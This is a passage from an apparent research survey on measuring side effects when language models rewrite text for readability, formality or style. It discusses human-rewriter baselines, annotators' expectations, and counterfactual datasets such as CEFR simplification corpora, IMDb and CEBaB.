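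The teachers rated 80% of GPT-4's rewrites and 84% of Llama's as within one level of the target. Most of the failures were at A1, and in 9 of those 11 cases the teachers judged that the source sentence could not be adjusted to that level. If they were right, those 9 failures should not count against the models.

Such judgments are still weaker evidence than an attempt. The teachers didn't try to write the A1 versions themselves, and seeing a model fail may have made a sentence look harder than it was. A simple check is to count how many of the successfully rewritten sentences the teachers had also called impossible, since each of those would be a proven mistake. The number of cases is small, and each sentence stood alone, whereas in a full lesson the writer could explain a difficult term once and then use it.

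An automatic classifier can also make feasible requests look impossible. One classifier placed only 42% of GPT-4's rewrites within one level of the target, about half the share that teachers did. It rated a sentence about "primary hypersomnias" as C1 even though the sentence explained the term, while the teachers rated it B1. Removing the term lowered the classifier's rating to B1. If a task requires the term and the benchmark relies on this classifier, there may be no rewrite that scores at the target level, even though Barayan and colleagues found that readers at the lower level could probably understand the sentence.

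Later work mostly improves the search. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to simplify English texts to set CEFR levels. Twenty teams submitted 48 entries, many of which revised their output repeatedly. *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (2025) presents an entry that generates varied simplifications and filters them by level, much like best-of-N. The competition's targets were A2 and B1, so its results don't show what is possible at A1.

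Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, did try A1. They had an 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model write up to seven simplifications of each short text. An automatic scorer picked the best and worst match for the target level, and they trained the model to prefer the best. The results at A1 depend heavily on who does the judging:

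| A1 rewrites | Educational texts | Science texts |
|---|---|---|
| On target before training (scorer) | 57% | 8.5% |
| On target after training (scorer) | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance above A1 in grammar (human) | 0.1 levels | 0.6 levels |
| Fluency, out of 5 (human) | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Content preserved, out of 5 (human) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Training completely removed the dependence on the source, as measured by the scorer. But the same scorer was also used to choose the training examples, and its ratings were off by half a level on average when Mustakova and Sorokin tested it. The human annotator still found the science texts too hard. At B1, the trained model's rewrites got about 4.9 out of 5 for both fluency and content, so the low ratings at A1 are associated with the extreme target. Humans rated only 20 rewrites at each level, and one person judged the grammar.

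One of the printed examples shows that a text can sometimes reach A1 without losing content. In the source text, researchers took 500 photographs of poor quality. The A1 version begins, in translation, "The scientists took many photos", which drops the number. The same model's A2 version begins "The scientists took 500 photos", which is just as short and simple, and beginners learn numbers early. Using that sentence in the A1 version would keep the number without making the text harder, so the model could have avoided this particular loss.

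## Human rewriters as the baseline

One good rewrite proves that a model could have avoided a side effect, but it doesn't show how often a competent writer would have. If nine out of ten editors also shorten a paragraph when asked for an easier version, a benchmark that penalizes a model for doing so holds it to a standard most editors don't meet. A human-rewriter baseline measures how often editors cause such side effects. People and models get the same source text, instruction, and limits on time, tools and number of attempts, and the evaluator compares the side effects in their rewrites.

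### Comparing at equal change

The comparison is fair only when the rewrites change the requested attribute by the same amount, because a writer who changes it less also disturbs other attributes less. The results of the TSAR 2025 simplification competition illustrate the problem. Alva-Manchego and colleagues scored each entry on its typical distance from the target, in CEFR levels, and on how much of the source's meaning it kept.

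| Entry | Distance from target level | Similarity in meaning to source |
|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP, run 1 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Archaeology, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.122 | 0.779 |
| SQUREL, run 3 | 1.153 | 0.979 |
| HOPE, run 1 | 1.428 | 0.945 |

The SQUREL entry would rank first on preserving meaning alone, but its method mainly replaced individual words, and it typically missed the target by more than a level.

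Dividing the side effect by the size of the change, as orthogonality does, doesn't solve this, because side effects may not grow in proportion to the change. For example, an editor making a paragraph slightly easier to read might replace "commence" with "start", which adds almost no length. Making it much easier to read also requires explaining technical terms, which adds more.

| Rewrite | Fall in difficulty | Rise in length | Orthogonality |
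|---|---|---|---|
| Editors, light | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Editors, moderate | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Editors, heavy | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Model | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The model looks worse than the moderate edits on added length and orthogonality, but it does better than editors who made the same change in difficulty. An evaluator therefore needs human rewrites at several levels of difficulty before subtracting the side effects of human editing from the model's.

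### Students and models revising the same essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, published in March 2026, Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues compared human and model revisions of the same drafts. The drafts and human revisions date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each of 86 university students wrote a newspaper-style opinion essay for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on the wording and substance of each draft, including its claims and evidence, and the student then revised it.

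Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tested each model with five separate instructions: make a general revision, make a "minimal" edit, edit the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. They also ran the models without the comments.

To measure changes in vocabulary, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the draft, P, and those of the revision, Q:

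JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and highest if they share no words.

The students' revisions mostly had divergence scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku distorted meaning the least of the three models, and its revisions averaged 0.476 with the general instruction and the expert's comments. GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly triple the students', with many essays above 0.7.

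The models' 31–56% drop in pronouns, mentioned in the first section, occurred under the "minimal" instruction. Under the general instruction, they used 40–60% fewer pronouns, 25–50% fewer determiners (words like "the" and "this") and 57–90% more adjectives. Students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. They also changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5% in most categories, while the models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%.

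Some of these changes would count as side effects in the rewriting test by Chang and colleagues, because their formality score is lower when more of the words are pronouns. If 8% of an essay's words are pronouns, halving them raises the score by 2 points, while a student who cuts them by 5% raises it by at most 0.2 points. Using fewer articles would cancel part of the rise.

### How good a baseline the students are

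The comparison shows that the models changed these essays far more than the students who wrote them did. It is weaker evidence that the models caused unnecessary side effects, because the students and the models had different tasks.

The students were revising their own essays. They knew what they had meant to say, had reasons to keep sentences they liked, and may not have wanted to spend more time revising. A professional editor working on someone else's draft might well have changed more. The students also responded to the expert's comments rather than the five instructions given to the models, and this task is closest to the general revision. They weren't asked to complete an essay from its first paragraph, so their revisions provide no baseline for that condition.

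The "minimal" instruction is the most misleading of the five. Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the prompt printed in their appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model could rewrite every sentence and still follow that prompt if it kept the length similar. The 31–56% drop in pronouns therefore shows how models rewrite freely at a similar length, not that they ignored a request for restraint. The vocabulary figures fit this reading. With the expert's comments, the three models' average divergence under the "minimal" prompt was between 0.570 and 0.616, higher than Claude Haiku's 0.476 under the general one.

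The grammar prompt did ask for restraint, and the models changed the meaning much less when given it. Without the expert's comments, the average shift in meaning was only 0.010 to 0.013 on a two-dimensional map of the essays' content. With the comments, it rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. But the comments could ask for better claims and evidence, so a model given both the comments and a request to fix grammar had conflicting instructions. Much of the extra shift may come from models acting on the comments.

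Some errors are clear without a human baseline because no grammatical correction requires them. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready.

The most important limitation for steering is that neither the students nor the models had to reach a set level of formality or difficulty, so we can't compare them at the same requested change. The models' larger shift in pronouns might be a side effect of improving the essay more, or it might be a habit that improved nothing. Telling these explanations apart would require having students and models aim for the same level of formality, for example, and then comparing the other attributes.

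The paper also reports a randomized experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. The experiment can't serve as a rewriting baseline because the writers had no source text. Participants with access also chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

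### What people do to length when they simplify

In simplification corpora, people did have an attribute to change, the difficulty of the text. Hubarava and Gao (2026) compared four English collections of difficult texts paired with simpler ones in *Taming CATS*. Three consist of single sentences, drawn respectively from medicine, public administration and Wikipedia. The fourth, Newsela, contains whole news articles that professional editors rewrote for children at up to four levels of difficulty.

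In the three sentence collections, the simple version was on average about as long as the original. That average can hide individual changes, because longer and shorter rewrites cancel out. A person simplifying a single sentence also has little opportunity to cut repetition or drop a side issue. Length varied more in Newsela, where editors could do both. However, readability shifted more than length did in both Newsela and the public administration set.

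In other human rewrites, people lengthened some texts, such as the biomedical abstracts, and shortened others, such as the consent form, which they cut by almost half. According to the dataset page *TSAR 2025 Shared Task on RCTS*, the longest source paragraph in the competition's sample data has 714 characters and the longest teacher-written simplification has 813, so at least one teacher made a text longer. The A2 version of a paragraph about NASA's tracking of asteroids begins with a definition, "Asteroids are small rocks in space", which the more advanced readers of the original didn't need.

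A benchmark therefore shouldn't use the same length allowance for every simplification task. The right allowance depends on how much readers already know, how much of the source is unnecessary, and whether the task permits cuts.

These corpora also show why an evaluator has to measure the requested change instead of assuming it happened. When Hubarava and Gao kept only pairs whose simple side was easier by all three of their readability formulas, they lost 10–30% of the pairs. A discarded pair is useful for a comparison at equal change in Flesch-Kincaid grade only if its Flesch-Kincaid grade fell. The losses were larger in collections that software had assembled. In the Wikipedia set, for instance, a program paired sentences from English Wikipedia with similar ones from Simple English Wikipedia. One sentence in a pair may not be a rewrite of the other, so their differences are poor evidence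 of what rewriting does.

Two other corpora would help with parts of a baseline. ASSET has ten crowd-written simplifications of each sentence, so it can be used to measure how much writers differ. In OneStopEnglish, teachers rewrote newspaper articles for three levels of language learner, and comparing the levels can show how side effects grow with the size of the change.

### Harder texts and more formal ones

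Simplification corpora have no examples of people making a text harder, a change Chang and colleagues often request. Reading the pairs backwards, with the difficult article treated as a rewrite of the easy one, would be misleading because the editor of the children's version left out details from the original. In reverse, those details look like additions, so a model that invented facts would seem to be doing what people do.

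Trott and Rivière (2024) tested both directions in a preregistered experiment with GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the easier versions 0.51 points above the originals and the harder versions 1.47 points below them. Comparing the side effects of the two kinds of edit would therefore mean comparing one change with another nearly three times as large.

The experiment is a useful precedent because human readers judged the requested change, but no people wrote versions to compare with the model's. Trott and Rivière capped each output at five tokens more than the source, which left the model almost no space to explain a difficult term. They also deleted the unfinished last sentence of any rewrite that hit the cap. For a fair comparison, human writers would need the same cap, and content that the cap removed shouldn't count as a side effect of the model.

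The usual human reference for formality is GYAFC, a corpus in which crowd workers rewrote sentences from Yahoo Answers, some from informal to formal and others from formal to informal. An evaluator could apply the length and readability formulas to both sets of rewrites to get a rough baseline for one-sentence requests. The baseline wouldn't cover a request for "slightly more formal" text, because the workers had no set amount of formality to reach. Rewrites of forum posts are also a poor guide to how a housing charity's notice would change.

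### Who should write the baseline

A human baseline depends on whom the evaluator recruits and what they have to gain. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra et al., 2026) uses data from an experiment that handled many of these issues well. People with relevant experience edited abstracts for 45 computer science papers, starting from either the original or an AI-written counterpart. They had an incentive to get their edited version accepted by at least two independent reviewers, who compared it with the starting text. The researchers recorded every keystroke in 891 sessions and dropped 22 in which the editor appeared to have used AI, leaving 869 sessions across 90 abstracts, or nearly ten per abstract.

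Rewarding editors for passing review encourages them to take care, but it may also make them cautious, because reviewers who check for faithfulness are most likely to approve edits that change very little. A steering baseline should pay people for reaching the requested level as well as for preserving the content.

What editors are told about a text's source also affects how they edit it. Telling editors with at least a master's degree that an abstract was AI-written reduced the share of restructuring edits by 16 percentage points and raised the share of word substitutions by 19. Telling them that a person had written it had roughly the opposite effect. The same editors would therefore produce different baselines for the same text depending on its label, so benchmark designers should hide the text's origin or tell every editor the same thing.

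Da Silva and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the same abstracts and, in one condition, the same instructions that people had received. In another test, they chose 200 places where a person had edited an abstract and asked the models to improve the same text. The models often changed more than that text. Explicitly telling them to stay within a word, phrase or sentence helped, but they still made significantly more changes at the sentence level or above than people did.

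That looks like a side effect by the human standard. But on the weakest abstracts, models that had to stay within the human editor's scope improved the writing less than models that got a list of qualities to improve, so some of the wider edits were apparently useful. Nobody requested a set amount of improvement in a particular attribute, so the results can't show how far a person would have had to edit to achieve the same gain.

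### How many writers and how many rewrites

The number of rewrites an evaluator needs depends on the question. Suppose writers who lower a text's difficulty by the same amount change its length by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the length axis. If these differences are independent, the average length change over n rewrites has a standard error of 0.10 / √n.

| Baseline | Standard error |
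|---|---|
| One rewrite of one source | 0.10 |
| Ten rewrites of one source, by ten writers | 0.03 |
| One rewrite of each of 64 sources, by 64 writers | 0.01 |
| 64 sources, shared between two writers with fixed habits | 0.07 |

One rewrite per source is therefore enough to estimate an average across a large benchmark, but not enough to judge the model's output on a particular source. The last row covers the case where all the variation comes from personal habits, such as one writer's preference for long explanations. Adding more sources doesn't help in that case, because the same two habits affect every text.

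TSAR 2025 is close to that last case. Two English teachers each simplified different items from the 80-item test set, so no item has two human versions at the same level. Alva-Manchego and colleagues couldn't calculate how far the teachers agreed, and they acknowledge that having a single reference per item is a limitation. They still based a third of each system's score on similarity to the teacher's version, so a system that wrote an equally good simplification in different words would lose points.

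Evaluators should also report enough about the people for others to judge the comparison, but many don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences from the model's test. If there is no human baseline, evaluators should explain why and give another point of reference. The same list would suit steering benchmarks if it also included the exact instruction and whether people could check their scores while writing.

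The result of comparing systems with human rewriters can depend on whether both had the same grader and number of attempts. Several TSAR teams generated many candidates and selected among them with an automatic grader of CEFR levels, and the winning entry generated up to 120 per paragraph. Three entries had a level error of 0.000, compared with an average of 0.6 for the teachers' own versions. But the error was measured with the organizers' grader, which some teams had used to choose their outputs, while the teachers wrote one version each from written guidelines. The grader also had an error of 0.34 levels on texts whose level was already known. A fair comparison would give the teachers the same grader and several attempts, or have other teachers judge the level of all the versions without knowing who wrote them.

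### Why typical writers are not the limit

A side effect that appears in both human and model rewrites may still be avoidable. Suppose ten editors each lower a paragraph's difficulty by 0.4, and they shorten it by 0.10 on average. A model that lowers difficulty by the same amount and also shortens the paragraph by 0.10 has matched the typical editor. But if one editor shortened it by only 0.02 and kept the content, at least 0.08 of the model's shortening was avoidable. A benchmark should therefore report both the average and the best acceptable human rewrite. The best of the ten should be checked again, because its small side effect may be due to measurement noise, especially for lexical diversity in short texts.

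People also share the habits that models learn from their writing. A council officer asked to write a formal notice in very easy English may well use "commence" and "in respect of" in the first draft. If most officers write this way, a baseline built from their drafts would make the same failure in a model look unavoidable, even though a plain-language editor could avoid it. The skill of the writers matters more than their number when a request goes against common habits.

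Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Simplicity*, tested models on simplifying words, sentence structure, whole sentences and documents, and found that the outputs were often better than the human-written references. Some of those references may be poor, and higher overall quality doesn't prove smaller side effects, but the result is still a good reason not to treat ordinary human references as an upper limit on model performance.

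In Da Silva and colleagues' study, human editing produced few significant improvements on five measures of writing, while models that received a list of the measured qualities improved three of them. The human editors had no such list and might have done better with one. The difference therefore shows that the average human edit was not the best possible, but it doesn't show that the models are better editors.

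### What published benchmarks include

No published steering benchmark appears to include a fully matched human baseline. In such a baseline, people and models would rewrite the same sources with the same instructions and target levels, and the evaluator would compare side effects between rewrites that changed the target attribute by the same amount. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

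| Study | People and models rewrote the same sources | Same instruction | Set target level | Human rewrites per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Yes | In one condition | No | About 10 |
| Alva-Manchego and colleagues | Yes | Similar task, different guidance | Yes | 1 per level |
| Trott and Rivière | No human rewriters | – | No | 0 |
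| Chang and colleagues | No human rewriters | – | Yes | 0 |

The TSAR data would be the easiest to extend. The teachers and the systems rewrote the same paragraphs for the same target levels, but the organizers did not score either group on changes in length or formality, and they reported a meaning-preservation figure only for the systems. An evaluator could calculate all three measures from the existing texts. Individual comparisons would be noisy because there is only one teacher's version per level, but the averages would give a first estimate of how much length people and systems add or remove at the same CEFR level.

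Adding human rewriters to the test by Chang and colleagues would take more work. If each rewrite took 20 minutes, all 2,048 requests would take about 680 hours, though a random sample of 200 would take only 67. Some requests would also be strange to give a person, since few writers have a feel for "slightly less diverse" vocabulary as a formula measures it. Their errors on that attribute would partly come from not knowing the formula. Difficulty, formality and length are easier to explain, and a baseline limited to those three would cover the formal but easy-to-read notice that the housing charity wants.

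## What people expect an instruction to change

Human rewrites show how writers carry out an instruction, but not what the person who gave it expected. Someone who asks for a more "professional" email probably expects it to become more formal too, and might be disappointed if it didn't, but doesn't expect it to become dishonest. The request mentions neither formality nor honesty, so a raw score counts both changes as side effects, though the user would object only to the dishonesty.

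An evaluator can separate unavoidable correlations from model failure by asking people whether they would expect a given instruction to bring a given change. The evaluator can then sort the changes into expected, unexpected and undecided. This question is harder to answer than whether two concepts differ, which is the only judgment Labroo and colleagues assume users can make.

### Comparing a model's associations with people's

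Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, used such answers to search for side effects in two small models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe each phrase by its effect on the model. The model edits its answers to 100 ethical questions to be, say, more enthusiastic. The researchers then calculate how the plain prompt "Edit RESPONSE" would have to change to make those enthusiastic edits more likely.
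2. Compare the phrases. If two phrases call for nearly the same change, the pair scores 1 in the model's table. If they call for opposing changes it scores −1, and anything in between scores 0.
3. Ask people. Annotators say whether they would expect text edited towards one phrase to become more like the other. Expected scores 1, unexpected −1, and neither 0.
4. Look for pairs where one table has 1 and the other has −1.
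5. Have the model write new texts with and without the phrase, and check whether the predicted change appears.

The calculation in the first step is a gradient:

v(w) = ∇ₑ log p(o_w | x₀), averaged over the 100 prompts

Here x₀ is the plain prompt and o_w is the text the model wrote when the prompt included the phrase w. The model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, and e is the list for "Edit". The gradient is the direction in which a small change to e raises the probability of o_w fastest. For Llama, two phrases count as alike if the cosine between their vectors is at least 0.98, and as opposed if it is below −0.5. For Mistral, the limits are 0.93 and −0.1.

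Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, provided the human labels. Labelling all 27,084 pairs would have cost too much, so they labelled only the 1,260 scored as alike or opposed in the model's table. Three workers labelled each pair, and a label of "expected" or "unexpected" counted only if all three agreed.

For the last step, Jones and colleagues used two tasks: editing answers to new ethical questions, and writing blog posts, memos and similar pieces. GPT-4 compared each text with a plain version and picked the one that was, for example, more dishonest. The table shows how often GPT-4 found the predicted change. The rates in brackets are for pairs chosen from the human labels alone.

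| Task and model | Unexpected change occurred | Expected change went into reverse | Pairs behind the last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, Mistral | 71.0% (44.0%) | 30.4% (10.9%) | 11 |
| Editing, Llama | 85.6% (43.2%) | 61.5% (14.1%) | 2 |
| Writing, Mistral | 66.5% (36.6%) | 29.8% (6.6%) | 11 |
| Writing, Llama | 79.7% (48.1%) | 28.0% (12.2%) | 3 |

The model's table helps to find unexpected changes. Its rates come from GPT-4 choosing between two texts, so if a phrase had no effect, GPT-4 would still pick the steered text about half the time, unless it declined to choose. A rate of 44% is therefore not evidence of a side effect, and a rate of 99% shows a consistent direction but does not measure the size of the change.

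The cosine is also symmetric, but expectations often aren't. Jones and colleagues want their vectors to capture that making a text "intelligent" always makes it "engaging" but not the reverse. For activation steering, where such one-way links are common, Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects.

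### Changes that people did not expect

The study's best-known examples concern "enthusiastic" and "witty". Some are based on human labels, and others on a second table of GPT-4's predictions of what people would expect.

| Instruction | The text became more | How often | Who called it unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic (Llama, writing) | Obnoxious | 99% | People |
| Enthusiastic (Llama, writing) | Dishonest | 97% | GPT-4 |
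| Witty (Llama, writing) | Cynical | 90% | People |
| Witty (Mistral, editing) | Harassing | 78% | GPT-4 |

GPT-4's guesses are a poor substitute for asking people what they expect. Its list of unexpected changes includes "brief" text becoming terse and "playful" text becoming whimsical, which most people would surely expect. Few people would expect enthusiastic text to become dishonest, so GPT-4 is probably right about that example. But a benchmark that relied on its labels would penalize models for doing what users wanted.

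In the printed example of dishonesty, the enthusiastic version of an article about the James Webb Space Telescope calls water vapour in the Martian atmosphere a "groundbreaking discovery", although astronomers had known about it for decades. This is a real fault that an enthusiastic science writer could easily have avoided. The example of "imaginative" becoming "obnoxious" is milder. It is a memo on carbon neutrality that describes air "as pure as a mountain breeze". A manager might find this tiresome, but it counts as much as an insult would towards the 99% rate for that pair.

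The annotators and the models also had different instructions. The annotators judged what should happen when someone makes an email, essay or blog post "more" witty, while the models in the writing task had to make the piece "maximally" witty. The editing task covered ethical disputes, and Mistral's "harassing" example is a string of jokes about companies using prison labour. A comedian given that subject might well offend too. Jones and colleagues had no human writers do either task, so we can't tell from the rates how much of the offence was avoidable.

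The labels mix two judgements, whether a change was expected and whether it was welcome. Annotators had to mark a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, with "insulting, angry, hateful" given as examples. Someone who thinks that jokes often offend people would still have had to call offensiveness an unexpected result of "humorous". Nearly all the unexpected changes in the Llama writing test are faults such as arrogance or cynicism, so "unexpected" here often means "unwelcome". Llama 3 8B, one of the models under test, also wrote the phrase definitions that annotators read.

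### Expected changes that fail to occur

A model can also disappoint a user by changing too little. Jones and colleagues call it an inadequate update when, for example, a request for a "thorough" text doesn't produce a more detailed one. If a benchmark measured thoroughness and detail on separate axes, a model that changed only thoroughness would have no side effects and a perfect orthogonality score. The user would still have reason to complain, so zero side effects is the wrong target for that pair.

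The problem extends beyond style. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests AI agents on requirements that users expect but never state. A person who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want to receive calls from emergency contacts, and an agent that silences everything has followed the instruction too literally.

The evidence that models often fail to make expected changes is much weaker than the evidence that they make unexpected ones. Across both tasks and models, the human labels produced only 27 candidate pairs, and in 18 of them the text moved in the expected direction more often than not. For instance, the method predicted that Llama's "evidence-based" writing would not become more formal, but it became more formal 90% of the time.

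"Professional" and "terse" is one of the nine remaining pairs. People expected professional text to be terser, but Llama's professional text was less terse than the plain version in 56% of cases. With 100 prompts, that is close to the result expected if the instruction had no effect on terseness. Having no effect is still a failure if users expect terser text, but the scoring counts only reversals, so it can miss this kind of failure.

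An expected change may also be missing because the plain version already had the attribute. A memo is fairly formal by default, so a request for a polite memo leaves little formality to add. An evaluator should check the level of the attribute in the finished text before treating a small change as a failure.

GPT-4's guesses are even less reliable here. It guessed that people expect hateful writing to be more formal and cynical writing to be more elegant. Llama's cynical texts were less elegant every time, so the method counted every one as a failure.

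### Tasks where linked attributes are wanted

Some kinds of writing are meant to blend two attributes. *Towards Attribute-Entangled Controllable Text Generation* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduces EBleT, a dataset of 293,403 greetings and good wishes collected from 12 websites. Each is written for one of 23 occasions and one of 34 kinds of recipient. A Christmas message for a boss might say that the boss keeps the office humming "like Santa's Workshop", which combines the occasion and the recipient in one image.

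Three students judged about 5,000 of the messages. They called a message entangled if it blended the two so well that it wouldn't suit another occasion or recipient, and about 82% passed. Huang and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and T5, both now outdated, to write such messages. They scored each message by counting the clauses with words related to both the occasion and the recipient, and added a bonus when the two kinds of word alternated. The best model scored 3.78, compared with 4.54 for the human messages. The score is crude, since "Merry Christmas to my boss" mentions both without any wit, but it gives credit for linking the occasion to the recipient, which a test of separate control would ignore or penalize.

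The user asks for both the occasion and the recipient, so blending them isn't strictly a side effect, but it causes one when someone edits the message. If a user wants to send the boss's Christmas message to a teacher instead, the line about the office no longer fits, and a good writer would find a new Christmas image for a classroom. A benchmark that penalized any change to the Christmas wording would favour "Merry Christmas to a great boss", where a model only has to replace the last word.

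### What expectations leave open

Two people can use the same words and expect different things. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) quotes an exchange from 1995 in which Arthur asks for a "city scene" and means skyscrapers, cars and smog, while Beth thinks of landscaped gardens and colourful people. Arthur would consider a picture without smog a failure, but Beth would consider it a success.

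Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, measured how open such descriptions are to interpretation. They showed 62 people descriptions of school essays, from "an introduction, a body, and a conclusion" to ideas that are "well argued". Participants wrote their interpretations of some descriptions and rated how open others were. Descriptions with higher ratings drew more distinct interpretations (a correlation of 0.73). Individual ratings agreed only weakly, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the average ratings closely matched the results of a separate ranking task. An evaluator who wants to know what people in general expect therefore needs many more than three annotators per pair.

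People's expectations also depend on how an instruction is worded. When Holter and colleagues added clarifying exchanges, the average rating of openness fell by 1.94 points on a five-point scale. In dialogues that later contradicted an earlier clarification, the average rating fell from 3.02 to 2.00 and then rose to 3.53. So labels for "easier to read" may be wrong for "easier to read, but keep every example".

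Jones and colleagues left out every pair on which their annotators disagreed. That makes sense for finding clear failures, but disagreement is often informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in datasets of human preferences come from causes such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style, rather than simple noise. People could easily disagree for these reasons about whether an easier paragraph should also be shorter. If 60% of users expect it to be shorter and 40% don't, a benchmark shouldn't drop the pair or treat the expectation as universal.

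The expected effects of an instruction may also depend on earlier messages. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) reports that the share of task prompts that only imply the requested action rose from 37.1% in 2023 to 52.0% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from including follow-up messages such as "Do the same for the rest", whose expected effects nobody can label without reading the conversation.

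Even when people all expect an instruction to change the same things, they may be wrong about what is feasible. They may not expect a consent form to get longer when it is made easier to read, though it may have to. They may also expect a formal notice to be hard to read only because most formal notices are.

An expected change can also be unwelcome. All three annotators expected "evidence-based" writing to be drier, and 81% of Llama's texts and 88% of Mistral's were, but few people who ask for evidence want dull writing. In a consent form, an expected loss of detail could harm a patient. Annotators should therefore answer separately whether they would expect a change and whether they would accept it.

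## Counterfactual text pairs as a reference

People can be wrong about whether an easier text has to be shorter. To check, someone can try to change a text's difficulty and nothing else. Such an attempt aims to produce a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a text that differ in one attribute and match in everything else. One set of restaurant reviews contains the sentence "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and an edited version in which the food was "above average". The editor improved the verdict on the food by adding one word and left the complaint about the service alone. If a model made the same change and also softened the complaint, we couldn't blame the language, because the editor's version shows that the complaint could stay the same.

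Editors who write counterfactual pairs are told to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest alone, while people making ordinary revisions can change whatever they like. If a second attribute changes in a counterfactual pair anyway, that is better evidence that the two are unavoidably linked, though the editor may have been careless. A pair in which only the target attribute changes is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the target could change by that amount in that source text without anything else changing.

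### What has to stay the same

*A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (Hu and Li, 2022) treats a rewrite as the answer to a causal question: what would this text have been if the attribute had been different? For the consent form sentence "The drug may cause thrombocytopenia", two answers are reasonable. One is the 15-word version, because a writer aiming for an easier text would have explained what platelets do, and the explanation takes more words. The other holds length fixed and so requires an accurate plain sentence of about five words, which may not exist.

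*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual in the first way, which includes the attribute's effects on other features. It calls such texts intractable to produce and uses language models to write approximations. But it instructs them to change other attributes as little as possible, which discourages the effects that the definition allows.

A steering evaluation can use both kinds of pair. Editors could write one easier version at a fixed length and another with no length limit, and readers could compare the two for content and fluency. If the fixed-length version is just as good, the extra length was avoidable. If several skilled editors can keep to the fixed length only by dropping a risk or writing badly, the extra length is probably unavoidable.

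### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, and asked two crowd workers to revise each one. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every revision and rejected about 2%. No revision passed for 60 of the reviews, which left 2,440 pairs.

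Reversing the sentiment is therefore feasible for nearly every review, and some edits leave the length unchanged. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Others added words, for instance by putting praise in quotation marks and inserting "who are they kidding?" The inspection checked whether the sentiment had changed and whether the text was spam, so it doesn't show how much length or formality changed on average. Running the usual formulas on the 2,440 pairs would measure this.

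Two workers given the same review mostly edited different places. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed only 25.5%, and this overlap fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for those of more than 300. So there are many ways to reverse the verdict of a long review, and one worker often reversed it without making an edit that the other had made.

The pairs also show that the correlation between mentions of a film's genre and sentiment in the original reviews was habitual. A small neural network trained on the originals classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, barely better than guessing. When Kaushik and colleagues added the revised reviews to the training data, genre stopped predicting sentiment, because the workers had reversed the verdict without changing the genre. A model that changed the genre when asked for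 a more positive review would be making an avoidable mistake.

However, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and they prefer looser edits that read more naturally. In one of the film reviews, a "fantastic" world became one that "is supposed to be fantastic", which is an odd way to criticize a film. Pairs like this are good evidence of what can stay fixed, but they probably understate how much changes when someone writes a natural review with the opposite verdict.

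### Restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time

The restaurant sentences above come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for testing methods that explain what a classifier responds to. It starts with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers edited them to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and were told to keep everything else constant. This expanded the set to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled every text on each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

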